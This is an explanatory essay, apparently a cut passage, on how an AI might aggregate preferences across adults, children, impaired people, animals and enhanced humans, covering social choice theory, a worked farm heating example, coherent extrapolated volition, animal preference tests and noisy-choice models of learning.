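# Aggregating preferences across beings with very different cognitive capacities

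## The problem and the steps it breaks into

Preference aggregation means combining what many individuals want, or what is good for them, into one decision. Elections, markets and committees all do this. Social choice theory, the field that studies such procedures, began with the French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet in the eighteenth century, and the American economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in the 1950s. Its textbook case is a group of voters who can all rank the options and differ only in how they rank them.

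Many decisions affect groups whose members differ widely in cognitive capacity. Ordinary adults share houses, farms and rivers with small children, people with severe cognitive impairments and animals. One day they may also share them with enhanced humans, whose mental abilities technology would have raised far beyond the present human range. A person who decides for such a group can leave it vague how much each member counts, but an artificial intelligence (AI) that spends a budget on everyone's behalf follows a procedure that somebody has to design.

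### Why there is no neutral setting

When a plan benefits one being but harms another, whatever the AI does settles the conflict. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) formalizes this by describing an AI system with a fixed input as a social choice function, a rule that takes in the preferences of everyone with a stake and returns one outcome. This description applies even if the system's designers never considered voting. If the outcome always follows one person's wishes, the rule is a dictatorship. If a being's wishes and welfare never affect the outcome, that being has a weight of zero.

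Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a scoring model learns to predict which answer people prefer. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) observe in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that this method largely sidesteps the question of how to reconcile people who disagree. But the training still combines their preferences into one ranking. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that in an idealised case, with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores, the scoring model ranks answers exactly as the Borda count would. Under that voting rule, an answer's score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen rival. Many developers first replace each split judgement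 with the majority's verdict, and the same training then ranks answers instead by how many rivals each one beats by majority.

The same ballots can produce different winners under different voting rules. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of 23 ballots over three options, A, B and C. The Borda count puts C first, instant-runoff voting puts A first, and a method called ranked pairs puts B first.

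### Three decisions before the first vote

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) divides the designer's task into three decisions: whose values the AI takes into account (standing), how to find out what each member of that group values (measurement), and how to combine those values (aggregation). Baum writes about people's ethical views, but the same decisions arise for preferences and welfare.

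A self-driving car illustrates all of these steps. It can go faster, which suits its passengers, or slower, which saves energy and so benefits nearly everyone else; a study that Baum cites found that programming alone could shift energy efficiency per mile by 13%. If the car learns its driving style from its passengers, the rest of the world has no standing. If one passenger is an environmentalist who drives fast, recording her driving and asking her how cars ought to drive would produce opposite answers, and either could be taken as her true view. Aggregation can also go wrong, as it did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from whoever wrote to it on Twitter. Tay soon began producing obscenities because a vocal minority wrote to it repeatedly, and each person's weight was in effect the number of messages they sent.

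Baum argues that designers cannot leave these questions to the process itself, because any process able to settle them already has members, a way of taking their views and a rule for combining them. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. Similarly, an AI that polls people on whether hens should count has already decided that people will answer and hens will not. Collecting more data doesn't settle the questions either. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that someone must still choose whose behaviour an AI learns values from, and that what people do or believe cannot by itself establish what ought to happen. Kevin Baum (not the Baum cited above) and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, conclude that pooling people's views only moves the moral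 choice, often to a place where it is harder to see.

The argument is sound, but the starting point it requires doesn't have to be permanent. The all-male electorates, after all, enlarged themselves. The argument also doesn't count against social choice in particular. Seth Baum thinks it strengthens the case for building an ethical view directly into the AI, but concedes that a view such as "maximise the welfare of all sentient beings" (beings whose experiences can feel good or bad) raises many of the same questions. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik present themselves as disagreeing with Conitzer and colleagues, who want social choice theory to guide AI training. But Conitzer and colleagues also ask which people to consult, in what form and by what rule, so the two positions are fairly close. The argument does show that no designer can call the opening settings neutral. People could also gain by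 tampering with those settings, a danger Seth Baum discusses in a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*.

When a group includes very different minds, measuring preferences and aggregating them each take several steps. Hens and infants cannot fill in a questionnaire, so measurement includes appointing proxies, which are people or systems that state the preferences or interests of those who can't. Conitzer and colleagues suggest dedicated representatives for small children and animals. Measurement also includes putting everyone's gains on a common scale. Aggregation involves setting weights, allotting influence over the decision and choosing a rule that combines all of this into one answer.

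### What there is to count

A being's preferences are what it wants or would choose, and its interests are what is good for it, whether or not it wants them. A child who refuses a vaccination prefers not to have it, but having it is usually in the child's interest. Adults' preferences can also differ from their interests. Gabriel notes that people want harmful things out of ignorance or addiction, and that people who have had very little may teach themselves to want little. Welfare is how well a life goes for the being living it, so whatever serves a being's interests raises its welfare. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare consists of pleasure, satisfied desires, or a longer list of goods such as knowledge and friendship.

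Moral status is how much a being's interests count morally for its own sake. Philosophers disagree about whether it comes in degrees. In *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020) ask whether the badness of a pain depends on who feels it. Unitarians say it does not, but on a hierarchical view the same pain matters more in a being of higher status.

A being's say is its influence over the decision, which can differ from how much its interests count. Parents and governments spend heavily on children, who have no vote. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imagined AI called Emma, with a mind much like an adult human's. People promote Emma's well-being when they benefit from doing so, but Emma can't vote, own property or enter contracts. The paper treats this exclusion as plausibly wrong in itself, because a rational agent has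 an interest in taking part in arrangements that affect it. That reason also applies to an enhanced human, but much less obviously to a hen.

### The farm example

To illustrate the steps, suppose an AI manages a farm where thirty beings live. Its heating budget covers only one of three buildings, a laboratory (L), the house (H) or the hen barn (B).

| Who | How many | Gain each from L | Gain each from H | Gain each from B |
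|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced adult | 1 | 30 | 4 | 0 |
| Ordinary adults | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Children | 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Adult with a severe cognitive impairment | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Hens | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Plain sum over all 30** | | **36** | **43** | **53** |

The numbers are invented, and enhanced humans do not yet exist. The table also assumes a common scale, on which a gain of 2 is as large for a hen as for a child. Whether anyone could justify such a scale is a separate, hard question.

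If the AI simply adds up the points, it heats the barn, but the three totals are made up very differently. Of the barn's 53 points, 40 come from the hens, each of which gains only a little. The house comes second, although it is the best plan for nine of the ten humans. The laboratory gets 36 points, 30 of them from one person.

### Rankings, numbers and weights

Information about preferences is ordinal if it gives only the order in which a being ranks the options. It is cardinal if it also allows comparisons between the sizes of gains. The enhanced adult ranks L above H above B, and this ranking would be the same if the gain from the laboratory were 5 instead of 30. If each of the 30 beings casts one vote for its favourite plan, with proxies voting for the hens, B gets 20 votes, H gets 9 and L gets 1. This outcome matches the plain sum only by coincidence. If each hen gained 0.1 from a warm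 barn instead of 2, the votes would be the same, but the barn's sum would fall from 53 to 15.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule based only on individuals' rankings can handle every possible set of rankings, always return a complete and consistent collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options using only individuals' rankings of those two, and avoid making one individual a dictator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces this result, where welfare is concerned, to a lack of comparability between individuals. Measuring welfare in cardinal numbers does not avoid the problem if each individual has a private scale. If the scales share a common unit, so that one being's gain can be twice another's, adding up gains becomes possible and meets all of Arrow's conditions.

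The general form of such a sum is

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

where x is a plan, uᵢ(x) is the gain of individual i from that plan and wᵢ is that individual's weight. The AI picks the plan with the largest W. Wojtowicz and colleagues write the alignment of AI with many people's preferences in this form, and for its justification they cite a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi from 1955. Harsanyi showed that if collective preferences obey the usual axioms of rational choice under risk, and are indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then they must take the form of a weighted sum. The theorem leaves the weights open. It could hardly do otherwise, since weights and units trade off against each other: multiply one being's gains by ten, divide its weight by ten, and W is the same. So "equal weights" means nothing until someone has fixed the common scale.

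Setting every weight to 1 gives the plain sums in the table. Now suppose the AI heats the house instead of the barn. If it is maximising a weighted sum in which every human has weight 1 and every hen has weight w, the barn is worth 13 + 40w, which is less than the house's 43 only if w is below 0.75. The AI is then treating a hen's gain as worth less than three quarters of an equal human gain, whatever its designers intended. An AI could also follow a rule that is not a weighted sum, such as judging each plan by how the worst-off being fares. Choosing such a rule also means deciding whose gains matter most, and applying it requires knowing how well off each being is to begin with, which the farm table does not record.

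Equal weights satisfy anonymity, the condition that swapping two individuals doesn't change the result. In symbols, if v is the rule and π any reshuffling of the individuals, v(x₁, …, xₙ) = v(x_π(1), …, x_π(n)). If the enhanced adult's row is exchanged with that of one ordinary adult, so that the ordinary adult now gains 30 from the laboratory, the plain sums are still 36, 43 and 53. But if the enhanced adult has a weight of 2, the laboratory scores 66 before the exchange and 37 after it, because the result now depends on who receives the 30 points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that majority voting rules with unequal weights also violate anonymity.

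Anonymity does not fully guarantee equal treatment. It applies to a fixed set of individuals, so it can't be used to decide whether hens belong in the set, and it applies to their gains however those were worked out. Baum and Slavkovik leave it off their list of minimal conditions for combining moral values because its force may depend on what the numbers represent. A defender of hierarchy can accept anonymity among beings of equal status and reject it for the farm as a whole.

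### Four places where capacity can enter

Cognitive capacity can affect whether a being counts at all, which can change the outcome even when every gain and weight stays the same. If only beings that can plan ahead count, for example, the hens are excluded, the barn's total falls to 13 and the AI heats the house. A stricter test might exclude the children and the impaired adult too. The totals for the seven people left are 36 for the laboratory, 28 for the house and 6 for the barn, so the AI heats the laboratory.

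Cognitive capacity can also affect the size of a being's gains. The Rethink Priorities essay *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* defines capacity for welfare, also called welfare range, as the distance between the best and worst a being's life can go. Memory and foresight may widen that range. The philosopher Peter Singer, a unitarian, holds that a human dying of cancer probably suffers more than a mouse does, partly because the human understands what is happening. The enhanced adult's 30 could have a similar explanation. But the range only limits how large a gain can be. A being with a wide range may still gain little from a particular plan, and the children gain more from a warm house than the enhanced adult does.

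The third place is the weight given to each being's welfare. The same essay proposes status-adjusted welfare, which multiplies an amount of welfare by a number from 0 to 1 that represents moral status. Unitarians give every being with moral standing the same number. Someone who gives the humans 1 and the hens 0.5 gets 33 for the barn, so the house has the higher total.

Last, capacity can affect how much say a being has. Suppose everyone agrees that a hen's gains count in full, but only the ten humans vote, and each votes for the plan that is best for them. Heating the house wins by nine votes to one. An AI that maximised the plain sum would heat the barn, although no hen had voted. Seth Baum mentions the obvious argument for giving animals less of a vote, that humans are more cognitively sophisticated, and adds that the same argument would give humans less of a vote than enhanced beings.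 Anyone who relies on capacity to rank humans above hens, whether in votes or in weights, needs a reason to stop at the present human level.

Because a difference in capacity can enter the calculation in several places, it can be counted twice. Suppose the enhanced adult gains 30 from the laboratory because of an unusual ability to understand and enjoy the work there, and someone argues that a being with such abilities deserves double weight. The laboratory then goes from 36 to 66, the house goes from 43 to 47, and the barn stays at 53, so the plan that came last now comes first. But the gain of 30 already reflected the adult's ability. The same mistake can count against the hens if a designer records their gains as small because their minds are simple and then halves the weight of those gains for the same reason.

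The Rethink Priorities essay raises this worry about double counting for views on which capacity for welfare itself confers moral status. A life that can contain more good is already more valuable for that reason, and it is unclear why it should also get extra weight. A defender of hierarchy can answer that status rests on something else, such as the capacity for rational choice. This avoids double counting only to the extent that rational choice has not already made the gains larger. The defender must also explain why an ability that doesn't affect how much a being can gain or lose should make its gains and losses matter more.

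## Deciding who is included

An AI's designers must decide whose gains to count before it can measure or weigh them. In the farm example, leaving out the hens is enough to move the heating from the barn to the house. Most writing on AI ethics does not consider whether to include animals. Singer and Tse (2023), in *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, found no discussion of animals in 77 courses on AI or computer ethics. They found some in 7 of more than 200 papers and books, and in 1 of 72 statements of AI principles, which came from the Serbian government.

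Three possible rules are to count only existing humans, everyone the decision affects, or every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. All three include small children and people with severe cognitive impairments. They can differ over animals, future people and machines that might one day be conscious.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known humans-only proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as the goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He uses "volition" to mean what a person would choose if they made no mistakes. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his volition is to have box B.

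The AI would model the minds of all living people and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act only on the wishes that these extrapolated people share. The strength and clarity of a preference would count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak, confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. The result could also replace the procedure itself. For example, Yudkowsky would let extrapolated humanity decide whether to include chimpanzees in the next round.

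Nobody knows how to build this, and Yudkowsky himself thinks it is far too hard for a first attempt at advanced AI. It is still a useful case because he has defended its membership rule in detail.

### Why all humans but no other mammals

Yudkowsky, in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives three reasons for leaving other mammals out. First, humans might be wrong to think mammals matter. If mammals do matter, better-informed humans would realize it and their extrapolated wishes would protect mammals, whereas including mammals from the start could make an error permanent. Second, he argues that nobody knows what an animal's extrapolated preferences would look like. In his example, the animals outvote humanity and choose a world in which they rule, with godlike powers, over other animals that suffer. Third, he appeals to fairness between people who disagree. Those who care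 about animals can use their share of influence to protect them, and programmers have no special reason to favor those people in advance.

Yudkowsky concedes that the first two reasons would also justify excluding most of humanity. Programmers could say that they might be wrong to count other people, or that strangers' extrapolated wishes might turn out to be horrible, and then extrapolate only themselves. He therefore relies mainly on fairness among those who could object, which excludes other mammals because they don't fund the project, allow it to go ahead or get angry at people who try to take over the world. "Everyone now alive" is also a Schelling point, a solution that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. Yudkowsky leaves out the dead as well to keep this boundary simple, although the living could decide to add them.

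But babies don't fund or permit anything either. Yudkowsky includes very young children and uncontacted tribes because ignoring powerless living people seems unfair, they will live in the future the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence, and the boundary stays simple. In the 2004 essay, he also discusses infants and people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease. He fears that an AI extrapolating each of them alone might find minds too simple to want what others would call rescue. A six-month-old, for example, has no wish to become an adult. Partly for this reason, Yudkowsky would extrapolate humanity together, so that other people's wishes can affect what happens to the infant.

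Several of these reasons apply to animals too. Hens and dogs may also live in the future that the AI shapes, and plenty of people would take offence on their behalf. The worry about strange extrapolated wishes applies to infants almost as much as to hens. Including only humans has the advantage of simplicity, since a designer can do it without first working out which animals or machines are sentient. However, Adrià Moret points out in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that extrapolating a single person's wishes would be simpler still, and nobody thinks that makes it better.

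### Protection through human concern

Animals outside the base would still have some protection, because many of the humans inside it care about them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also relies on this indirect inclusion. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*, he describes a machine that necessarily acts "in the service of human preferences". According to Moret, Russell holds that these preferences already include animals' well-being, and that an AI that also counted animals directly would care about them more than humans do.

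In the farm example, if only the humans count, the house gets 43 points and the barn gets 13. The barn catches up only if the ten humans together gain 30 points from knowing that the hens are warm, or 3 points each. An ordinary adult gains only 4 points from a warm house, so everyone would have to care about the hens nearly as much as most of them care about their own heating. If only one person cared, that person would have to gain all 30 points. The hens' own 40 points are not counted, so if a warm barn did each hen twice as much good, the totals would stay the same unless some human noticed and cared.

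Yudkowsky expects the protection to hold because few people in a world with a superintelligence would gain much from hurting animals, so a small minority that strongly opposed it should be decisive. This is plausible where people give up almost nothing by being kind. It doesn't help the hens on the farm, where nine of the ten humans want the heat for themselves. Giving determined minorities this much influence also creates a risk. Suppose groups bargain over the future, and a lottery makes one person dictator if they fail to agree. If 1% of people truly wanted to create hell for everyone else, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good, they could demand control of everything in return for not carrying out the threat. Yudkowsky accepted this objection from Thomas Cederborg in 2023 and agreed that bargaining should not start from such a lottery.

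Indirect inclusion works best for beings whom someone in the base loves. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and Baum thinks that leaving them out might matter little as long as their parents are included. He is much more worried about future generations, since people tend to value future events less than present ones. Baum also cites a poll in which most Americans opposed a range of enhancement technologies, so an AI that served only today's humans might prevent enhanced humans from existing.

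Farm animals are in a worse position than children, because the people who decide about them often profit from treating them badly. Robots already manage livestock in some places. Baum warns that if they learn their values only from humans, they could continue the abuses of factory farming, or make them worse by taking over from farmhands who feel some empathy for the animals and following management's priorities instead. Robots that also learned from the animals might find better ways to treat them. They might also conclude that the animals should go free, so direct inclusion can require humans to give up a good deal.

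However, factory farming is only moderate evidence against CEV, since CEV would follow what people would want on reflection rather than what they do now. Yudkowsky lists keeping chimpanzees in cages among the practices that later generations might regard as crimes. But reflection could also leave people with wishes that are bad for animals. The forum discussion *Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post-ASI futures* raises the possibility that some people's extrapolated volition would be to keep parts of nature as they are, or to live a pastoral life among unmodified animals. People who wanted to end suffering in the wild would then face opponents who cared just as much as they did.

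Yudkowsky also admits that a majority might be selfish. In one of his scenarios, 80% of extrapolated humanity votes to let anyone with computing power create sentient beings and torture them, and he calls this "a real possibility". He later suggested a safeguard that would let the project's contributors reject the result through their extrapolated wishes. If they did, the AI would extrapolate humanity again, leaving out any part of it that would disregard others if it had unchecked power. The victims would still have no direct say, and would depend on the contributors being kinder than the majority. Mistakes may also be hard to correct later. According to *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?*, shaping the values that AIs learn before humans hand over control could be the last chance to influence how future animals fare.

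### Moret's case for including all sentient beings

Moret proposes a sentientist version of CEV that would extrapolate the volitions of all sentient beings, including new ones once they are created. Moret assumes that sentient beings matter morally and says this is widely accepted. The argument's first premise is Baum's point that designers themselves have to decide who has standing.

The next premise rests on an analogy with a CEV that extrapolated only men, or only the chief executive of the company that built the AI. Almost nobody would accept a men-only CEV just because men might, after enough reflection, give women's interests the same weight as their own. They also might not, and women would then have to live with the result. An ordinary CEV puts all non-human beings in this position, since their interests count only as far as humans turn out to care about them. If this risk is a strong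 reason against excluding women, it is also a strong reason against excluding animals.

Two further premises make the case more urgent. The first is that people tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, so humans would probably neglect animals more than men would neglect women. Moret asks how far anyone would trust a men-only CEV if men had treated women as humans now treat factory-farmed animals. The second is that a civilisation with a superintelligence might spread wild animals to other planets or run vast numbers of simulated minds. Digital minds might take few resources to copy, wild populations sustain themselves without help, and the suffering of both is easy to overlook. Neglect could therefore lead to far more suffering than has ever occurred on Earth. Even a modest chance of such a bad outcome counts heavily in favour of including the potential victims in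 the base.

A defender of CEV can reply that only the men-only version would cause conflict, because women would protest their exclusion and hens wouldn't. But a being can be wronged even if it can't protest, as infants can.

Most people would think it wrong for a CEV to leave out only orphaned infants, even though neither the infants nor their parents would protest. The risk of harm to the infants explains this judgement better than the ability to object does.

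The worry about strange animal preferences remains, since many animals hunt and their extrapolated wishes might favour violence. Moret answers that their prey would be included too, and that the wish to escape intense suffering is probably the strongest any sentient being can have, so a plan that caused suffering on a huge scale would meet enormous opposition. This is a fair answer to the most extreme scenarios, but a weaker one to milder conflicts, in which very numerous animals want land or resources that humans also want.

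Moret also concedes that trying to build the sentientist version might backfire. An AI designed to value digital minds might create a great many of them and fail to detect their suffering. A mistake that reversed the AI's goal would be especially terrible if the goal covered every sentient being. And if powerful people strongly preferred a humans-only AI, pushing for a wider one could provoke a backlash that left animals worse off. Moret therefore concludes only that there are very strong reasons for the sentientist version, which other reasons might outweigh.

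A more modest proposal avoids some of these dangers. *AI Alignment*, a paper that Moret wrote with Singer, Tse and Soenke Ziesche, argues for preventing harm to animals when this doesn't require significant sacrifices. That would protect animals in those cases without relying on anyone's extrapolated concern. It probably wouldn't get the barn heated, because the humans would lose 30 points if the barn were heated instead of the house.

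### Everyone the decision affects

Most people would probably not vote for an AI that gave animals' interests equal consideration, so building one might seem undemocratic. Moret replies that this objection assumes only humans have a claim to representation. Moret appeals to the all-affected principle in democratic theory, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have some influence over it. The principle is one answer to the boundary problem, the question of who is entitled to vote. Baum compares the question of standing to this problem, citing 2005 work by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius.

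The political theorist Robert Goodin showed in 2007 that the principle becomes circular if it covers only those whom the decision actually affects, because who is affected depends on what the group decides. On the farm, for example, the hens gain nothing from the laboratory or the house. If the AI leaves them out, it heats the house, which doesn't change their lives, so leaving them out looks justified. If it includes them, it heats the barn, which does affect them, so including them looks justified too. Goodin proposed including everyone whom any of the available options might affect, which brings in all 30 beings on the farm. He accepted that, applied consistently, this rule would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

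The all-affected principle excludes hardly anybody when applied to a superintelligence, whose choices could reach everyone. It also needs a definition of "affected". A factory can affect a river by polluting it, and Baum notes that people have proposed standing for plants, ecosystems and even non-living environments. But presumably nothing feels good or bad to a river. If being affected means that one's experiences can go better or worse, the principle covers the sentient beings within the decision's reach, and designers have to find out which beings those are.

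### Beings that might be sentient

Hens are a fairly clear case. Moret cites wide agreement and strong evidence that vertebrates and many invertebrates are sentient. Other cases are less certain. Baum, writing a few years earlier, described the research on fish as inconclusive but cited some evidence of sentience in crayfish.

The philosopher Jeff Sebo argues that designers, like anyone else, shouldn't wait for proof that a being can suffer, because harming one that might suffer risks a real wrong, and some risk of harm is worse than none. Moret uses this reasoning to include every being with a non-negligible chance of sentience. Yudkowsky thinks uncertainty favors leaving mammals out at first, because humans can add them later but might be unable to remove them. The two are worried about different mistakes. Wrongly excluding a being can leave it to suffer, and the humans who benefit may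 never choose to include it, while wrongly including one can take resources from beings who certainly matter. Sebo's argument holds when all else is equal, but all else isn't equal when beings compete for resources, as on the farm, where heating the barn means leaving the house cold.

One way to take both mistakes into account is to multiply a being's possible gains by the probability that it is sentient, which Sebo calls the expected value principle. In the farm example, this probability replaces the earlier weight w, so the barn scores higher than the house only if the hens' probability of being sentient is above 0.75. At a probability of 0.9, the barn gets 49 points and is chosen. At 0.1, it gets 17 and is rejected, whereas a rule that counted every possibly sentient being in full would still give it 53. The discount reflects doubt about whether the hens feel anything, not a lower moral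 status, so it should disappear if we become certain that they do.

Even with discounting, very numerous beings can dominate the result. If a million mites each had a 1% chance of being sentient and a possible gain of 0.01 from a plan, they would add 100 expected points to it, almost twice the barn's total. To avoid this, a designer could treat very small probabilities as zero, but would then have to set a cut-off and explain why a being just below it should count for nothing.

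## Finding out what each being wants

The farm table lists what everyone gains, but a real AI would have to estimate those gains from what beings say and choose, how they behave, and what happens in their bodies. Some of this evidence is missing for some of the farm's residents, and a method that suits adults can underestimate everyone else's gains without anyone noticing.

### What evidence there is for each group

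The evidence an AI needs depends on its goal. According to *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals* (2021), an AI that carries out a being's intentions needs the being to report them, while one that follows revealed preferences can infer what the being wants from its behaviour. An AI that promotes a being's well-being can also use bodily signs such as stress hormones. Adult humans can provide all three kinds of evidence, but hens cannot report their intentions. The paper recommends giving AI systems the raw data on animals rather than people's conclusions, because people who use animals for meat or fur have a stake in those conclusions.

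Many people with cognitive impairments can speak for themselves. *Factors Associated with Self and Informant Ratings of the Quality of Life* covered 351 people with dementia living in care facilities, of whom 226 (64%) could rate their own quality of life on a standard scale. *Improving the experience of dementia and enhancing active life*, the plan for another dementia study, notes that people with up to moderately severe impairment can answer questionnaires, and that many with severe dementia can still describe their feelings. An AI that skipped the farm's impaired adult because of a diagnosis could miss good evidence.

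People who speak little or not at all can still choose. *Assessing Preferences for Animals in Children with Autism* describes how psychologists test what they prefer. At first, psychologists placed one item at a time in front of a person and recorded which items the person approached. Later they offered two items side by side, which better predicted what would work as a reward. These tests identify rewards more reliably than suggestions from parents and caregivers alone. A small child on the farm could choose between a warm room and a cool one in the same way.

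The enhanced adult could presumably describe its wishes in more detail than anyone else, but the others might be unable to check its description.

### Letting animals pay for what they want

The simplest animal test offers two options, for example at the two ends of a T-shaped maze, and records which one the animal enters first or stays with longer. This shows which option the animal prefers, but not how strongly. The result can also depend on the apparatus. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues, 2025) describes mice that had strongly preferred almond milk to apple juice in earlier tests. In a T-maze, the same mice went to both sides equally often and hardly drank anything, so the maze results alone would have suggested that they had no preference.

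Researchers measure how strongly an animal wants something by making it work to get it. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* explains these consumer demand tests, in which an animal has to press a lever or push through a weighted barrier to reach something. As the effort required rises, animals cut back sharply on luxuries but keep working for necessities. Researchers often use food as the standard for comparison. For example, *Are Turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo) Motivated to Avoid Excreta-Soiled Substrate?* compared how hard turkeys would push a door to reach different kinds of flooring with how hard they would push to reach feed.

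*Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough, 2001) is a classic study of this kind. Fur farms keep mink in wire cages about 0.9 m long, with a nest box but no water to swim in. Critics said this frustrated the animals, while others pointed to their good health and breeding as signs that they had adapted. The researchers housed eight male and eight female farm-raised mink in separate standard cages, each connected to seven extra compartments. One compartment gave access to a pool about 1.5 m long and 20 cm deep. Others contained a raised platform, a second nest site, a tunnel, toys such as tennis balls, and new objects such as traffic cones, which the researchers changed every day. The seventh was empty, to show how much the mink valued extra space itself. The researchers weighted the entrance doors with 0 to 1.25 kg, using each weight for a week.

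The manuscript of *The welfare of fur-farmed mink* reports four measures of value: the total effort the mink spent on each compartment, the heaviest door they would push to reach it, how little their visits declined as the doors got heavier, and consumer surplus, an economic measure of what a good is worth to a buyer beyond its price. The pool ranked highest on all four. The researchers then shut 14 mink out of one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured the stress hormone cortisol in their urine. Cortisol rose by 33.8% without the pool and by 50.0% without food, but did not rise without the second nest site or the empty compartment.

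The paper treats the mink's responses to losing the pool and losing food as indistinguishable, but a study of 14 animals could easily miss a real difference. The mink whose cortisol rose most after losing the pool also tended to become more active. Cortisol is involved in metabolism as well as stress, so the rise doesn't measure distress alone.

Later research supports the study only in part. The European Food Safety Authority's review, *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, also reports that mink will work hard to reach open water, but in some studies they worked just as hard for a nest box with hay, contact with another mink or a running wheel. Mink swim little. One study recorded average swimming bouts of 2 to 55 seconds, and the review suggests that water matters to them more as something to explore than as somewhere to swim. The test showed that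 the mink wanted the pool, but the researchers still had to interpret why.

### What these tests leave out

*Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* warns that animals may not choose what is best for their health, and that preferring something doesn't prove they suffer without it. A preference test that lasts a few weeks is also a poor guide to their long-term interests.

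Preferences also change with the time and setting of the test. According to *An effective environmental enrichment framework*, cattle prefer pasture in the evening, when they want to lie down, and a feedlot in the morning, when they want to eat. *Is out of sight out of mind?* tested six mink with food, a bath, a toy and social contact, with each resource sometimes close enough to see or smell and sometimes distant and screened off. These cues affected four of the five measures of motivation. The fifth, the greatest effort the mink would make to reach a resource, stayed the same, which is a reason to trust it more than the others.

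Animals also can't show how much they would value something they have never experienced. The European review describes mink that grew up with a small bowl of open water and then lost it for four months. They showed more repetitive behaviour and chewed their tails more than mink that had never had one. Having the water had apparently made them want it, and they were frustrated when it was removed. On the farm, hens that have always lived in a cold barn can't show how much they would value a warm one, and once they have tried it, the cold barn may be worse for them than it was before.

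### The noisy-choice model

Every being sometimes picks the worse option by mistake, so an AI that learns from choices needs a model of error. According to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the most common one in machine learning is Boltzmann rationality. For a choice between A and B, it gives

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × d))

where d is how much more the being truly gains from A than from B, and b is how reliably it picks what is better for it. If b is 0, the being chooses at random. As b grows, it picks the better option more and more often. Mistakes also become rarer as d grows, because a large difference is easier to notice than a small one.

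Suppose two beings would each gain 2 from A. The first has a b of 1 and chooses A 88% of the time. The second has a b of 0.25 and chooses A only 62% of the time. An AI that sees these choices can work backwards, because the formula implies that

b × d = ln(P / (1 − P))

For the first being, the right-hand side is 2, and for the second it is 0.5. If the AI assumes that b is 1 for both, it concludes that the second being gains only 0.5, a quarter of its true gain. Even if the designer meant to weight both beings equally, the AI multiplies the second being's gains by 0.25 because of how that being chooses.

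Researchers commonly assume that b is 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) note in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work often left b out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or gave it some other fixed value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also describes 1 as the usual assumption. It mentions one alternative, in which people follow the formula 90% of the time and otherwise choose at random, but this too treats everyone alike.

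The error could change the decision on the farm. If the hens have a b of 0.25 and the AI assumes 1, it records a gain of 0.5 for each hen instead of 2. The barn's total falls from 53 to 23, and the AI heats the house. If the children and the impaired adult have a b of 0.5, their recorded gains are halved too. The house then drops from 43 to 35.5, just below the laboratory's 36, so the AI heats the laboratory. An unusually reliable chooser gains from the same error. If the enhanced adult has a b of 2, the AI doubles all of its gains. (The AI could not read a gain as large as 30 from a single kind of choice, because the adult would practically never choose the worse option. It would have to add up smaller trade-offs, each with the same distortion.)

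Pooling everyone's choices has a similar effect. Suppose the second being prefers B to A by 2 points, and the first prefers A to B by the same amount. If each makes the same number of choices, the first picks A 88% of the time and the second picks A 38% of the time, so A wins 63% overall. The AI learns that A is better, even though the two preferences are equally strong. Halpern and colleagues point out that standard training treats the people who compare answers as interchangeable, and their disagreements as noisy readings of one common truth. Many of the alternatives they survey also start from the share of people who prefer each answer. If an AI estimates that share from single choices, a being that chooses erratically has less influence, because some of its choices count against the option it prefers.

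The meaning of b also depends on whether d measures what a being wants or what is good for it. A child who reliably picks sweets over medicine is quite good at getting what it wants. But if d measures what is good for the child, its b is negative, and an AI that assumed a b of 1 would conclude that the medicine was bad for the child.

### Why choices cannot separate reliability from gain

The AI can't estimate b for each being from its choices alone, because the formula contains only the product of b and d. A being with a b of 0.25 and a gain of 2 chooses A 62% of the time, and so does one with a b of 1 and a gain of 0.5, or a b of 0.05 and a gain of 10. More observations would make the 62% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which of these pairs is right. For example, a hen that hardly cares about warmth can choose it just as often as one that cares a great deal but often picks the wrong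 door.

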